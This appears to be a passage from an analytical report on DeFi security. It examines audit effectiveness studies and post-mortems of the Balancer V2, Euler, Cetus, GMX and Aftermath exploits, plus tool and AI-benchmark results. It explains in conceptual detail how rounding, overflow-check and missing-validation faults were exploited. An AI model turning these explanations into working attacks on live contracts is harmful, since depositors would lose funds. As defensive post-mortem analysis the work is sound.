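Both datasets leave out protocols that lost nothing, and counting them could reverse the conclusion about audits. Suppose 30 protocols are hacked in a year, 20 of them audited. If the market contains 800 audited and 200 unaudited protocols, the hack rates are 2.5% and 5%, and audits look useful. If it contains 400 audited and 600 unaudited protocols, the rates are 5% and 1.7%, and audits look harmful. Beyer's yearly figures have the same problem. Audited protocols accounted for 37 of 53 incidents in 2023 but 17 of 59 in 2025, which may be because audits improved or because more unaudited projects launched.

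A fair comparison also has to take a protocol's age into account, since one that has been open for three years has had more chances to fail than one that opened last week. The risk also changes with age. Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Smart Contracts* that nearly 80% of hacks came within six months of launch, though that figure may be somewhat too high because they could follow the newest protocols for only a few months.

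In the simplest comparison, audited protocols were exploited less often than unaudited ones. In *SoK*, Zhou and colleagues matched their incidents to 776 protocols on Ethereum and BNB Chain. Attackers had hit 4.1% of the audited protocols (23 of 563) and 15.5% of the unaudited ones (33 of 213). The researchers infer that an audit can cut the probability of an exploit by a factor of four, but call this a rough approximation because it rests on 56 cases.

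Timing is a bigger problem than sample size. The researchers recorded audit status in June 2022, after the attacks. Protocols that survived had more time to get an audit, while those that collapsed after a hack may never have got one, and both effects make audits look more protective than they were. Protocols that commissioned their first audit because of a hack would make audits look less protective. In a separate analysis of incidents alone, the researchers found no strong evidence that earlier audits and emergency stops, taken together, reduced the harm.

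Landsman and colleagues studied 4,108 protocols that launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 46% had an audit before launch, the only kind the study counted. In the raw data, audited protocols were more likely to be hacked than unaudited ones. Riskier projects may be more likely to buy audits, so the researchers compared audited protocols with unaudited ones that had similar features, such as oracles, funding and number of blockchains. The difference was then no longer statistically significant.

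The researchers also tried an instrumental variable, an outside event that pushes some projects to get audits for reasons unrelated to their own risk. In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check whether a protocol had an audit, which the researchers argue put the most pressure on protocols governed by token holders. They again found no significant effect. This is weak evidence that audits do nothing. Only about 200 protocols in the sample were hacked, and the FBI's advice had only a modest effect on who bought audits, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

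The paper also reports that "top-tier" auditors, meaning those with the largest market share, reduce breaches. The support for this is mixed. One method found no significant effect. Another relied on the release of ChatGPT, on the theory that teams with public code could now check it themselves and had less need for an expensive auditor. This method works only if ChatGPT affects hacks solely through the choice of auditor, which isn't true if teams use it to find bugs. The estimate is also implausible. Read as a change in probability, the coefficient of −1.71 means a fall of 171 percentage points, when only 4% of protocols were hacked within six months. A third method, based on differences between blockchains, also favored the large firms. The paper found fewer breaches after protocols adopted bug bounties, but its attempt to establish cause used the same ChatGPT argument. *Auditing decentralized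 finance (DeFi) protocols* (Lyandres, 2024), a short summary of the project, more cautiously calls the evidence "descriptive".

*ASRI* justifies its yes-or-no measure by citing a strong correlation between missing audits and exploits. Zhou and colleagues' raw percentages fit that claim, but the larger study's results do not. Both studies also record only whether a protocol was audited, which could hide a real benefit. Suppose audits prevented half of all failures inside their scope and none outside it. Without audits, the 20 inside-scope incidents that Gattermayer and colleagues found would have been 40, and the 46 outside would have stayed the same. Audits would therefore have reduced total incidents by only 23%, from 86 to 66, leaving aside the two unresolved ones. To measure the benefit inside audits' scope, researchers would need to know which code each audit covered, including at protocols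 that never had an incident.

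## A worked case: Balancer V2

Balancer is an exchange built from liquidity pools. On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $120 million from pools in its second version, V2, and from copies of V2 on other blockchains. In a statement quoted by The Record, Balancer cited "extensive auditing by top firms" and a long-running bug bounty. Both claims were true. OpenZeppelin, Trail of Bits, Certora and ABDK Consulting had all examined parts of V2, and Certora had proved theorems about its stable pools. The attack exploited a rounding assumption that was correct in early 2021 but stopped being correct that July.

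### What the pools promised

A contract called the Vault holds the tokens of every V2 pool, and each pool's contract calculates prices. Depositors receive Balancer Pool Tokens (BPT), which are shares in one pool. Most of the losses came from Composable Stable Pools, which hold tokens that trade near parity or at a known exchange rate. A typical pair is ether and a staked ether token, which is worth slightly more than one ether because it earns interest.

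Depositors accept that market prices may move, but they rely on a promise that other people's trades won't take value out of their shares. The pool computes a figure called D from its balances, which stands for its total value. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) gives the approximate price of a share:

*price of one BPT ≈ D ÷ number of BPT*

A trade at the right price leaves D unchanged, and the trading fee raises it slightly. If faulty arithmetic lowers D instead, BPT become too cheap, and anyone who obtains them at that price gains at the other depositors' expense.

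### The comment and the override

Contracts on Ethereum calculate with whole numbers. They record a balance as a count of the token's smallest unit, which for ether is a billionth of a billionth of one ether. Division drops any remainder unless the programmer arranges otherwise, so exchange developers have to choose whether to round up or down at each step. The usual rule is to round in the pool's favor, which costs the trader almost nothing.

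Balancer's code broke the rule in one function, `_upscale`, which converts amounts to a common scale before the pool prices a trade. It multiplies the amount by a scaling factor and always rounds down. When a trader has specified the exact amount to receive, it should round up, because rounding down makes the pool charge for slightly less than it sends. The developers knew about the inconsistency, but wrote in a comment beside the function that they expected its impact to be minimal and that "there's no rounding error unless `_scalingFactor()` is overriden".

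A contract overrides a function when it builds on shared code but replaces that function. In early 2021 the scaling factor only corrected for the number of decimals a token uses, so it was a power of ten, and multiplying a whole number by it left no fraction to drop. On 16 July 2021 the developers added a pool type called MetaStablePool, which overrode the function to also multiply by the token's exchange rate. They did the same for Linear Pools on 1 September, and on 20 September for the type they later renamed ComposableStablePool. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin four days after the attack, traced these dates and found that a later version of the comment still included the word "minimal" but not the condition about overriding. Certora's excerpt from the code includes the condition, so the two firms were probably quoting different versions.

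When the factor includes an exchange rate, nearly every multiplication leaves a fraction. Brener and colleagues use a rate of about 1.0581 and show the loss for several amounts, including 50 units. The other two rows apply the same rate.

| Amount in smallest units | Exact result | Result after rounding down | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000,000 | 52,906,620.43 | 52,906,620 | about one part in 120 million |
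| 50 | 52.91 | 52 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 10.58 | 10 | 5.5% |

At 10 units the exchange rate has no effect, so the pool values the more valuable token the same as the cheaper one. In normal trading this doesn't matter, because 50 of ether's smallest units are worth far less than a cent and the transaction fee would exceed any gain. The error becomes dangerous only if the pool holds so little that such amounts move its prices and someone can repeat the trade cheaply.

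Balancer V2 let traders swap BPT inside the pool like any other token, and its Vault let them run up debts during a batch of trades and settle only at the end. A pool could therefore be almost empty for part of a single transaction. According to Brener and colleagues, a check in the pool's own calculation would have made such large shifts fail if balances had been normal.

### Who examined what

OpenZeppelin had warned Balancer about this class of fault before V2 existed. In an audit of the first version, a separate codebase, OpenZeppelin reported that rounding errors were "not always in favor of the pool". It rated the finding low severity because fees would normally exceed the gain, but noted that an attack might be profitable under extreme conditions. For instance, if a token were worth $1 million, an error of 0.000004 tokens would yield $4 per transaction. The auditors recommended rounding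 in the pool's favor everywhere, so that nobody would have to work out which conditions made an attack profitable.

Several firms then reviewed different parts of V2. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* and Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) describe each firm's own work. Vladimirov and Khovratovich's *Balancer-v2 Review* (2022), for ABDK Consulting, covered 15 files, mostly about administrative permissions. Trail of Bits' *Managed Pools* (2022) concerns a different type of pool. The most recent review was of BEX, an exchange that the blockchain Berachain built from V2's code. 0xIcingdeath, Xiaoming90 and colleagues (2024) reviewed it for the audit network Spearbit in *Bera Bex Security Review*.

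| Date | Reviewer or change | Scope | Bearing on the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Mar 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Vault, StablePool, WeightedPool and the code they depend on | The comment was still correct |
| Apr 2021 | Trail of Bits | An early version of V2 | Fault absent, similar rounding errors found |
| 16 Jul 2021 | Developers add MetaStablePool | | First override |
| 23 Aug–10 Sep 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Changes to StablePool and the StableMath library | Pools with the override out of scope |
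| 1 and 20 Sep 2021 | Developers add Linear Pools and the future ComposableStablePool | | Two more overrides |
| Oct 2021 | Trail of Bits | Linear Pools | Rounding issue reported with "undetermined severity" |
| May 2022 | Vladimirov and Khovratovich | 15 files, mostly on permissions | No pool mathematics |
| 2022 | Certora | Stable Pools | Two properties proved, both compatible with the fault |
| Sep 2022 | Trail of Bits | Composable Stable Pools | StableMath library excluded |
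| Oct 2022 | Trail of Bits | Managed Pools | Three informational findings |
| Sep–Oct 2024 | 0xIcingdeath and colleagues | Berachain's copy of V2 | Ten findings, none rated above low |

Trail of Bits came closest to identifying the flaw before the 2025 attack. In its April 2021 review, its fuzzer found several rounding errors, and the auditors added an appendix on how to manage rounding throughout the code. In October they reported the rounding issue in Linear Pools but could not tell whether it was exploitable with those pools' settings. They recommended fuzz tests to check the direction of rounding in every calculation. Trail of Bits now describes the fault behind the 2025 attack as the same one it reported then.

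The ABDK report shows a weakness in dividing code among auditors. In one entry, the reviewers note that they had not read several supporting files. Balancer replied that earlier audits had covered them and that nothing meaningful had changed since. (The report's opening list counts these files as reviewed, perhaps because ABDK read them later.) Relying on earlier audits is a reasonable way to save money, but an unchanged file can become unsafe when other code starts using it differently. The arithmetic in `_upscale` stayed the same, but the new pools passed it numbers it had not been designed for.

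The report by 0xIcingdeath and colleagues lists Balancer's past vulnerabilities, including wrong rounding directions that affected Composable Stable Pools. It recommends that Berachain document each one and check that its copy of Balancer addressed it. Berachain acknowledged the risk, but the report records no fix. A year later, the copy was vulnerable to the same attack as the original.

### What Certora proved

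Certora examined the Stable Pools by hand and with the Prover, its software for formal verification. It proved two properties:

- Users' BPT balances never add up to more than the total supply of BPT.
- Nobody can create new BPT without a corresponding increase in the pool's total assets.

After the attack, Certora named two others that would have caught the fault:

- Swapping one token for another and then back never yields more than the original amount.
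- No user operation lowers the value of a single BPT.

A small example shows why the proved properties don't imply the missing ones. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens of equal value and users hold 1,000 BPT, so each BPT is worth one token. A trader takes out 100 tokens and, because of a rounding error, pays in only 99. Users still hold 1,000 BPT, which is no more than the supply, and nobody has created any. Both proved properties still hold, but each BPT is now worth 0.999 tokens. A trader who can repeat this could drain most of the pool while both properties continue to hold.

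The proved properties limit the number of BPT and the conditions for creating them, so they don't constrain a swap between two other tokens, which leaves the number of BPT unchanged. The rule about the value of a BPT applies to every operation, including this one. It also covers long sequences, because if no single trade lowers the value, no series of trades can.

Summaries of the proofs overstated what had been proved. Certora writes that the properties ensured that users' balances "always reflected actual underlying assets held by the pool", but the first property doesn't mention assets and the second applies only when somebody creates BPT. Rekt's *Balancer* goes further and reports that Certora had verified that the supply of BPT could never exceed total assets. That isn't one of the two properties Certora lists.

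Choosing a better property might not have been enough. Certora had replaced the pool's mathematical functions with simplified versions to make the proofs manageable, and it acknowledges that this can hide small rounding errors that build up. A proof about a model that doesn't round would not cover rounding in the real pool.

### The August 2023 vulnerability

On 11 August 2023, an outside researcher reported that anyone could drain Balancer's Boosted Pools, which held about a fifth of the roughly $1 billion in the protocol. Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review* traces the vulnerability to a rounding error in Linear Pools, the components of Boosted Pools. For the smallest amounts, a Linear Pool exchanged an interest-bearing token one for one with the plain token, regardless of their exchange rate.

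The bottom row of the rounding table shows this effect. In 2021, the developers had overridden the scaling function for three pool types, including Linear Pools. The 2023 attack also depended on tradable BPT and delayed settlement. The two faults were therefore closely related and probably came from the same function, although Immunefi doesn't name it. Trail of Bits had reported a rounding issue of undetermined severity in Linear Pools in October 2021. The 2023 report showed that rounding in those pools could be critical, and Balancer paid the researcher $1 million for it.

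Balancer protected most of the money. It paused the newest Composable Stable Pools, known as V5, but could not pause the Linear Pools. Most of the Linear Pools used wrapper tokens with replaceable code, so the team could block swaps by replacing that code. It asked everyone else to withdraw. The amount at risk fell from $242 million to $40 million. Attacks began five days after the public warning, and BlockSec put the thefts at more than $2.12 million.

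Balancer's main lesson was that it needed to be able to pause pools for longer. V2 pools could be paused only for a limited time after release, so that users would not depend on the team's goodwill forever. Balancer's *Reentrancy Vulnerability Scope Expanded* describes nested pools that, already in February 2023, could lose funds but could no longer be paused. In its post-mortem on the August vulnerability, which 0xIcingdeath and colleagues quote at length, the team called a three-month window "hopelessly naive" and credited "pure blind luck" for the fact that the wrappers could be replaced. The next pools, V6, could be paused for four years.

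But V6 kept the faulty rounding. After August 2023, the other pool types with an exchange rate in their scaling function were a clear place to look for related faults. None of the accounts that OpenZeppelin, Trail of Bits and Certora published after the 2025 attack describes such a search or mentions the 2023 case.

### The response in November 2025

The monitoring company Hypernative detected unusual swaps at 07:46 UTC, about a minute after the attack began in Certora's timeline. According to Rekt, its emergency controls had triggered within 20 minutes, and a minute later every pausable V6 pool was frozen. According to ForkLog's summary of Balancer's preliminary report, this automatic pause saved the V6 pools from heavy losses. The V5 pools took most of the damage. They were new enough to pause in 2023, but their pause window had expired by 2025.

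Certora identified the rounding error at 10:30 UTC. Most of the theft had taken little more than an hour, so this was too late for the V5 pools that attackers had drained, but it helped protect other pools. *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, a proposal by Xeonus and 0xDanko to Balancer's token holders, describes how Certora and Balancer moved $4.1 million out of MetaStable pools that had the same weakness. Judging by the proposal's block numbers, this happened about nine days after the attack.

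AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, citing Balancer's final post-mortem, reports that attackers stole $121.1 million and that rescuers "protected or recovered" $45.7 million, or 38%. The $45.7 million appears to include $19.3 million in V6 pools that was never stolen because the pause kept it safe. Without that amount, the recovery is $26.4 million, or 22%, and the attackers kept about $95 million, not the $75.4 million given in the article. BlockSec's later review describes about $45 million simply as "recovered".

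StakeWise, which issues a staked-ether token called osETH, recovered most of the money that was returned. The owners of its multisig used their administrative powers to take back 73.5% of the stolen osETH, worth about $19 million. Outside rescuers, who copied or overtook the attackers' transactions to return the money, secured another $3.9 million by Xeonus and 0xDanko's count. Xeonus and 0xDanko's proposal would return rescued funds only to depositors in the pool they came from. When depositors in two other drained pools asked about their share, a contributor replied that nobody had seen any recovery for those pools. Depositors who had relied on the same code therefore fared very differently, depending on which tokens their pool held and who happened to intervene.

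The damage spread to copies of V2. Bankless cites a DefiLlama count of 27 copies, most of them holding little money, and the first copycat attack came 53 minutes after the original. Berachain's operators halted their blockchain, and a rescuer returned about $12.9 million taken from BEX. The Sonic blockchain froze $3.3 million from its exchange Beets, but CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* reports that the attacker got around the freeze. The safety of a copy's users depended partly on whether the operators of the underlying blockchain were willing and able to intervene.

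The value held in Balancer fell by 58% within days, from $443 million to $186 million, according to AMBCrypto. Balancer Labs, the company behind the protocol, shut down in March 2026, according to the online encyclopedia IQ.wiki.

### What changed in V3

Balancer had already released a third version, V3, with different arithmetic, and Certora and Trail of Bits both confirmed that it didn't have the fault. The V3 Vault does all the scaling, pools calculate with 18 decimals throughout, and every calculation has an explicit rounding direction. A separate mechanism for interest-bearing tokens replaces the composable pools. Certora also checked the round-trip rule, that swapping back and forth gains nothing, but only for a simplified pool. The real calculations were too complex for its Prover, so it added tests for them. Certora accepts that the rule doesn't exclude every attack. After the attack,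 Balancer added limits that block extreme pool states and gave new pools longer pause powers, according to a post on the exchange MEXC.

Balancer's design was simpler in v3, but Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) still lists 21 findings from six weeks of work. Three were high-severity faults that could have let someone drain the Vault, and the auditors again marked two findings as undetermined.

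### The auditors' accounts compared

As far as the published record shows, all three firms describe their own scope accurately, but some of their explanations are weaker than they look. OpenZeppelin says the vulnerable code was "added after the OpenZeppelin audit concluded". By its own dates, all three overrides were added after its first audit, but not all of them were added after its second. MetaStablePool had been in the code for five weeks when the second audit began, and the Linear Pools arrived during it. The second audit covered only changes to StablePool and its mathematics, so the auditors had no duty to examine the new pool types. But they were reviewing the library those changes affected while one pool type already broke the condition in the comment.

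Trail of Bits points out that its 2022 review of Composable Stable Pools excluded the StableMath library. But the faulty rounding happens in `_upscale`, before the pool calls that library. The exclusion would have made it much harder to see how the lost fraction affected D, but it doesn't by itself explain why the review missed the wrong rounding direction. That depends on whether the shared scaling code was in scope, which the firm does not make clear.

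Its other explanation is that the industry didn't treat arithmetic as a serious risk in 2021, when the largest thefts came from stolen keys, faulty access controls and compromised websites. That is fair for 2021, when Trail of Bits rated the arithmetic in Linear Pools "Moderate". It would now rate any code without a comprehensive rounding strategy "Weak". By 2023, though, a rounding fault had emptied the lending protocol Hundred Finance, and Balancer had found one in its own code. A similar fault hit Sonne Finance in 2024. Auditors had changed their standards by then, but the old reports still showed the earlier ratings, and the V5 pools still held depositors' money on the basis of reviews from 2021 and 2022.

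The firms also differ on remedies. Trail of Bits recommends fuzzing, and Certora proving stronger properties. Brener and colleagues argue that a protocol needs at least one long-term security partner instead of separate reviews with narrow scopes. That would address the right problem, but Balancer had worked with Certora for four years when it was attacked, so a long-term partner also needs to be responsible for the complete code.

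No auditor had that responsibility. OpenZeppelin had read the comment but was not asked to review the pools that broke its condition. Trail of Bits saw the rounding problem in one pool type and reviewed another but not its mathematics, and Certora simplified the arithmetic in its proofs. Only Balancer's developers worked on every part, and they had written the condition as a comment, which no tool enforces. An automated test that failed whenever a new pool type overrode the scaling function would have forced someone to reconsider the rounding in July 2021.

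## What code review and testing caught and missed

None of Balancer's auditors had reviewed all the relevant code. Auditors of the lender Euler and the exchange Aftermath reviewed the faulty code but missed the fault, and the same may be true of another exchange, Cetus. GMX failed because of an apparently unaudited fix. But auditors also find many serious faults before launch.

### Euler: a repair without the usual check

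Every account at Euler has to stay "healthy", meaning its collateral covers its debt. The security firm Veridise explains that many lending protocols have no single mechanism to enforce this rule. Developers must instead add a check to every function that could endanger an account. If they forget one, the code still compiles and may pass its tests.

Euler's developers left out a necessary check, despite an unusual number of audits. After the attack, chief executive Michael Bentley said that ten audits over two years had found "nothing higher than low risk", according to *Euler Finance hacked despite 10 audits in 2 years, says CEO*. The check was missing from `donateToReserves`, a function that lets users give part of their deposit to the protocol. If an account has $1,000 of collateral and $700 of debt, and its owner gives away $400, the remaining $600 no longer covers the debt, so the function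 should reject the donation. Euler's function allowed it. An ordinary user would never want to make such a donation, which is probably why nobody noticed the missing check, but in March 2023 an attacker found a way to profit from it and took $197 million.

Euler's *War & Peace*, the company's account of the attack, traces the donation function to an earlier bug fix. An outside researcher had reported a smaller bug through the bug bounty. It affected how new markets set their exchange rate, and all the earlier auditors had missed it. The team's fix worked for new markets, but some existing ones also needed their exchange rate corrected, and donations were a way to do that. Euler believes the original bug would have caused minimal losses.

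Sherlock audited the repair, contrary to rumors at the time that it was unaudited. Sherlock also insured Euler, so it stood to lose money if it missed a serious fault. The upgrade was live by July 2022. Rekt's *Euler Finance* reports that Sherlock later took responsibility for missing the fault. According to CryptoPotato, Omniscia, another of Euler's auditors, had not reviewed the function. These accounts identify no review of the function other than Sherlock's, so the total of ten audits is little evidence of how closely anyone examined it.

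The insurance also covered less than users might have expected. Euler describes its cover as $10 million, but The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023) puts it at up to $7 million and reports that Euler hit a policy limit tied to the size of Sherlock's pool of funds. The $4.5 million claim was about 2% of the loss. Users got their money back only because the attacker returned it. By then, a rise in the price of ether had made it worth about $240 million.

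Hacken's *Euler Finance Hack* notes that Euler's own tests never included a donation from an account that had borrowed, and never checked an account's health after a donation. A single test that did both would have exposed the fault.

### Cetus: a safety check with the wrong limit

Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, lost $223 million in May 2025. A depositor chooses how large a share of a pool to take, and the contract calculates how many tokens that share costs. Other depositors rely on the contract to charge the full price.

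The calculation uses very large numbers that must fit into a fixed number of digits. On a calculator with an eight-digit display that silently drops any digits further to the left, multiplying 1,000,005 by 100 would show 500 instead of 100,000,500. To prevent this, a program has to reject any number of 1,000,000 or more before multiplying. Cetus's contract had such a check, but its limit was far too high, equivalent to about 99,000,000 in this example. A huge price could therefore lose its leading digits and come out as almost zero.

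According to Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025), the audit firm OtterSec reviewed a version of the code for another blockchain, Aptos, in early 2023 and reported that this calculation had no check at all. The team added one, but when it moved the code to Sui a couple of months later, the check there had the wrong limit. OtterSec and another firm, MoveBit, audited the Sui version and missed the error. A third firm, Zellic, reported only informational findings in April 2025, the month before the attack.

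Dedaub suggests that the arithmetic library may have been outside the scope of these audits. Reviewers may also have trusted Move, Sui's programming language, too much. Move stops a program when an addition or multiplication produces too large a number, but not when a bit shift does, and this calculation used a bit shift. The faulty function also had "checked" in its name, so anyone reading the code that called it could easily have been reassured.

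Cetus blames a flaw in an open-source library. The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library* reports that Cetus also denied social media claims that an earlier audit had flagged the cause. That denial appears to concern a different finding and doesn't contradict Dedaub. OtterSec had reported a missing check on Aptos, while the fault on Sui was an incorrect check. No auditor is known to have reported the exact fault, but the team already knew that this calculation needed protection.

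Cetus said it had been among the Sui projects that invested most in audits, according to Blockworks' *Sui shares details on $220M Cetus exploit, vows to step up security*. It has since promised to publish its test coverage, the proportion of its code that its tests run. Even 100% coverage alone wouldn't have revealed this fault, because a test can run the faulty check with an ordinary deposit and never use a number near the limit.

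### GMX V1: two figures that had to change together

Traders on GMX bet on rising or falling prices against a shared pool of money. In the first version, V1, depositors hold pool shares called GLP and rely on the contracts to price them according to the pool's value. That value includes traders' losses on open bets that prices will fall, known as shorts. The contracts estimate these losses from the total size of all shorts and the average price at which traders opened them.

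Suppose traders have $1,000 in shorts, opened at an average price of $100, and the price is now $110. They have lost 10%, or $100. Someone then opens another $1,000 short at $110. That position hasn't lost anything, so total losses should stay at $100. If the contracts record the new size of $2,000 but keep the old average price, they calculate a loss of $200 and overstate the pool's value by $100.

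In 2022 the investment firm Collider found a bug in GMX that moved the price of its GLP token away from fair value. GMX paid Collider a $1 million bounty, according to The Block's *GMX granted $1 million bug bounty to Collider's research arm*. GMX then began tracking the average price of short positions in a new contract but left their total size in the old one, whose code it could not replace. In July 2025 an attacker changed the size without updating the average and took $42 million. The attacker returned most of it two days later in exchange for a bounty of about $5 million.

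CertiK's *GMX Incident Analysis* traces the fault to this repair, and Rekt's *GMX* quotes the same conclusion from PeckShield. BlockSec's *#4 GMX Incident* (2026) instead emphasizes an older weakness. One contract had a guard against reentrancy, but the guard did not stop an outsider from calling other GMX contracts before the first had finished executing. Both explanations can be right, since the older weakness allowed these calls, which the repair then made profitable.

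Reviewers may have seen the older weakness and dismissed it. In Sherlock's *GMX Exchange Hack Explained*, the security researcher Panprog says that users had once been allowed to call the vault directly, so a way to do it again didn't look dangerous. He or she adds that reviewers often rate harmless-looking reentrancy as low severity at most, and may not report it. Panprog is guessing what the reviewers thought, but Balancer's auditors had likewise seen rounding errors and couldn't show that they mattered.

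Rekt lists only two formal audits. One, from 2021, covered GMX's predecessor, and the other, from September 2022, did not cover the interactions involved in the attack. GMX changed several of the relevant functions afterward. Halborn's *Explained* states that the repair was not audited.

### Aftermath: a fee below zero

Aftermath runs an exchange on Sui for perpetual futures, which are bets on prices with no end date. It lets outside developers build trading websites and charge a fee, up to a maximum that each trader approves. The code checked that the fee was no higher than the maximum, but not that it was at least zero. A negative fee passed the check, and subtracting it from the trader's account increased the balance. BlockSec's *~$15.9M Lost* (2026) notes that the code which settled trades also accepted negative fees, so the error wasn't caught there either. The exchange lost $1.14 million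 on 29 April 2026.

Aftermath says the fault behind the exploit entered its code on 29 August 2025, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Sui Perps Exploit Victims Get a Sheet, A Warning*. OtterSec audited those changes in November but missed the fault, and the attack came five months later. Aftermath concluded that manual review "is insufficient in 2026". It commissioned another audit from a different firm and is investing more in AI security tools.

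Missing checks for negative numbers keep recurring. BlockSec reports that the bridge Symbiosis lost an estimated $770,000 in September 2026 because a program outside the blockchain subtracted a fee from deposits without checking whether it was negative. A smaller attack, on Denaria, also depended on a missing check of this kind. Denaria's team had rewritten part of the code after its last external audit, and BlockSec traces a rounding fault to that change.

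### Automated tools against 127 attacks

Before language models became useful for this work, *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2024) tested whether automated tools could have prevented real attacks. The study started from the 181 attacks that Zhou and colleagues had collected and kept the 127 that involved a contract's code or a protocol's financial design. From 75 tools, it chose five that run without instructions from the user, including a fuzzer, a symbolic execution tool and programs that search code for known dangerous patterns.

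| | Attacks | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks in the study | 127 | $2.33 billion |
| Of a type that at least one tool was built to detect | 32 | $272 million |
| Detected by at least one tool | 11 | $149 million |

All 11 involved reentrancy, and the dataset contains only 13 attacks of that type, so the tools found most of the reentrancy attacks and no others. The largest group, with 42 attacks, came from missing logic or missing checks. None of the five tools covered this group, which would include the faults at Euler and Aftermath. A tool can detect reentrancy from the pattern of the code, but it can check that borrowers stay solvent only if someone specifies that requirement.

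Some tools let users supply such rules. Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that these tools could have prevented 47 of the attacks. That is the sum of the 42 attacks with missing logic or checks and the five with logic errors, so it seems to be an upper limit, reached only if users had written the right rules and the tools had caught every case.

The researchers also surveyed 49 developers and auditors. About 59% of the developers and 48% of the auditors used tools that can detect logic faults. Most auditors (76%) spent no more than a fifth of an audit using security tools, and 38% did not find them useful. False alarms may be one reason, since auditors have to sort through every warning. Auditors preferred tools that raise few false alarms, while developers cared more about not missing faults.

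### AI-assisted review

Language models can work out from a project's documentation what its code is supposed to do, so they might catch missing checks that pattern-matching tools can't. In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests whether AI agents can find, fix and exploit serious faults in smart contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) lists 117 faults, while The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports 120, drawn from 40 audits.

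| Task | Best reported model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6% |
| Fix it | GPT-5.3-Codex | 41.5% |
| Exploit it | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% |

The agents struggled most with finding faults. TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* reports that they sometimes stopped after finding one issue. The three scores are not directly comparable because the fixing and exploiting tests used fewer faults. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so the scores probably understate what AI can do now.

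OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the benchmark and found problems with the method, including at least four faults labeled as high severity that nobody could exploit in practice. The detection score measures how many of the known faults an agent finds, so by itself it doesn't penalize false alarms. Human auditors had already found the faults in the benchmark, so an AI agent could get a perfect score and still miss a fault like the one at Cetus, which several firms overlooked.

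Zellic, which sells audits, says some audit providers now do worse than the leading language models. It says the models are very good at finding surface-level coding mistakes but weaker at finding faults in a protocol's design. If that is right, AI should do well on cases like Aftermath's negative fee, where the mistake is visible in a few lines. The GMX fault would be harder to find, because each contract looked reasonable and the fault came from how they worked together.

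### Faults caught before launch

Auditors catch many faults, even at firms that have missed important ones. Zellic reviewed Cetus in April 2025 and did not report the fault that attackers exploited in May. That month, its auditors completed 36 audits and found 58 bugs of medium severity or worse, according to Zellic (2025). Sixteen were critical, and 13 of those were coding mistakes. Zellic graded the bugs itself, and attackers might never have found some of them, but even a few critical bugs could have cost more than all 36 audits.

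Enzyme, a platform for running investment funds on a blockchain, hired ChainSecurity to review an extension that connects its funds to the second version of GMX. ChainSecurity's *Enzyme Sulu Extensions XVIII* lists functional correctness and asset solvency among the main properties examined. The auditors found that functional correctness "did not hold" because the code could overstate the collateral a fund was able to claim. Someone could also temporarily make a position look less valuable by hiding part of its value in a fee. Both faults broke the rule that a position's reported value must match its actual value, which is close to the rule that failed in GMX V1. Enzyme resolved both after seeing the interim report.

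Sherlock's own contracts went through more than one review. Trail of Bits' *Sherlock Protocol V2* (2021) lists nine issues, two of them high severity, from a four-week audit in December 2021. One high-severity fault could have left money behind when Sherlock switched investment strategies. A medium-severity fault could have blocked an insurance payout if the insured protocol changed its representative after filing a claim. Euler filed a claim with Sherlock fifteen months after the audit.

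A month after that audit, 40 outside reviewers spent a week examining Sherlock's contracts, competing for rewards. Code4rena's *Sherlock contest* (2022) lists further medium-risk findings, including a reentrancy fault, and nine low-risk ones. Some of the code may have changed between the two reviews, but the contest suggests that an experienced firm can miss faults even after four weeks of work.

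Fuzzing has also caught bugs, such as the rounding errors that Trail of Bits' fuzzer found in an early version of Balancer V2. It is especially useful for faults that appear only after several actions in a row. Euler's missing check was such a fault, because a donation is harmless until the account has a debt. A contract with ten functions needs only ten tests to try each function once, but there are 1,000 possible sequences of three calls. Developers can't write all of those tests by hand, but a fuzzer can run the sequences quickly and check the same invariant after every call.

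For its second version, Euler commissioned custom fuzz tests and formal verification, and brought in Certora and other experts during the design phase. CryptoSlate also counts 29 audits by 12 firms and a public contest with more than 600 participants. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Euler Vault Kit Smart Contracts* (2024) is one of the published reports. The fuzz tests may matter more than the number of audits, because developers can write the health rule once and have the fuzzer check every function against it, including ones they add later.

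### Rules that would have exposed the missed faults

For each of the four attacks, a short rule and a simple test would have been enough to reveal the fault.

| Protocol | Rule | Test that would have failed | Time from faulty change to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | No action by a user may leave their account unhealthy | Donate from an account with a debt, then check its health | 8 months |
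| Cetus | The safety check must reject every number that is too large | Give it a number just above the correct limit | About 2 years |
| GMX V1 | Opening a position at the market price must not change the price of GLP | Compare the price before and after, for every way of opening a position | About 3 years |
| Aftermath | A fee is never negative | Submit a negative fee | 8 months |

In three of these cases, somebody had recognized the rule before the attack, so writing it did not require hindsight. Euler's developers enforced the health rule elsewhere in the protocol. OtterSec had told Cetus's team that the calculation needed a check, and Collider had shown GMX that its two figures could diverge. Each team fixed the immediate problem, but no working test applied the rule to the rest of the code or to later versions.

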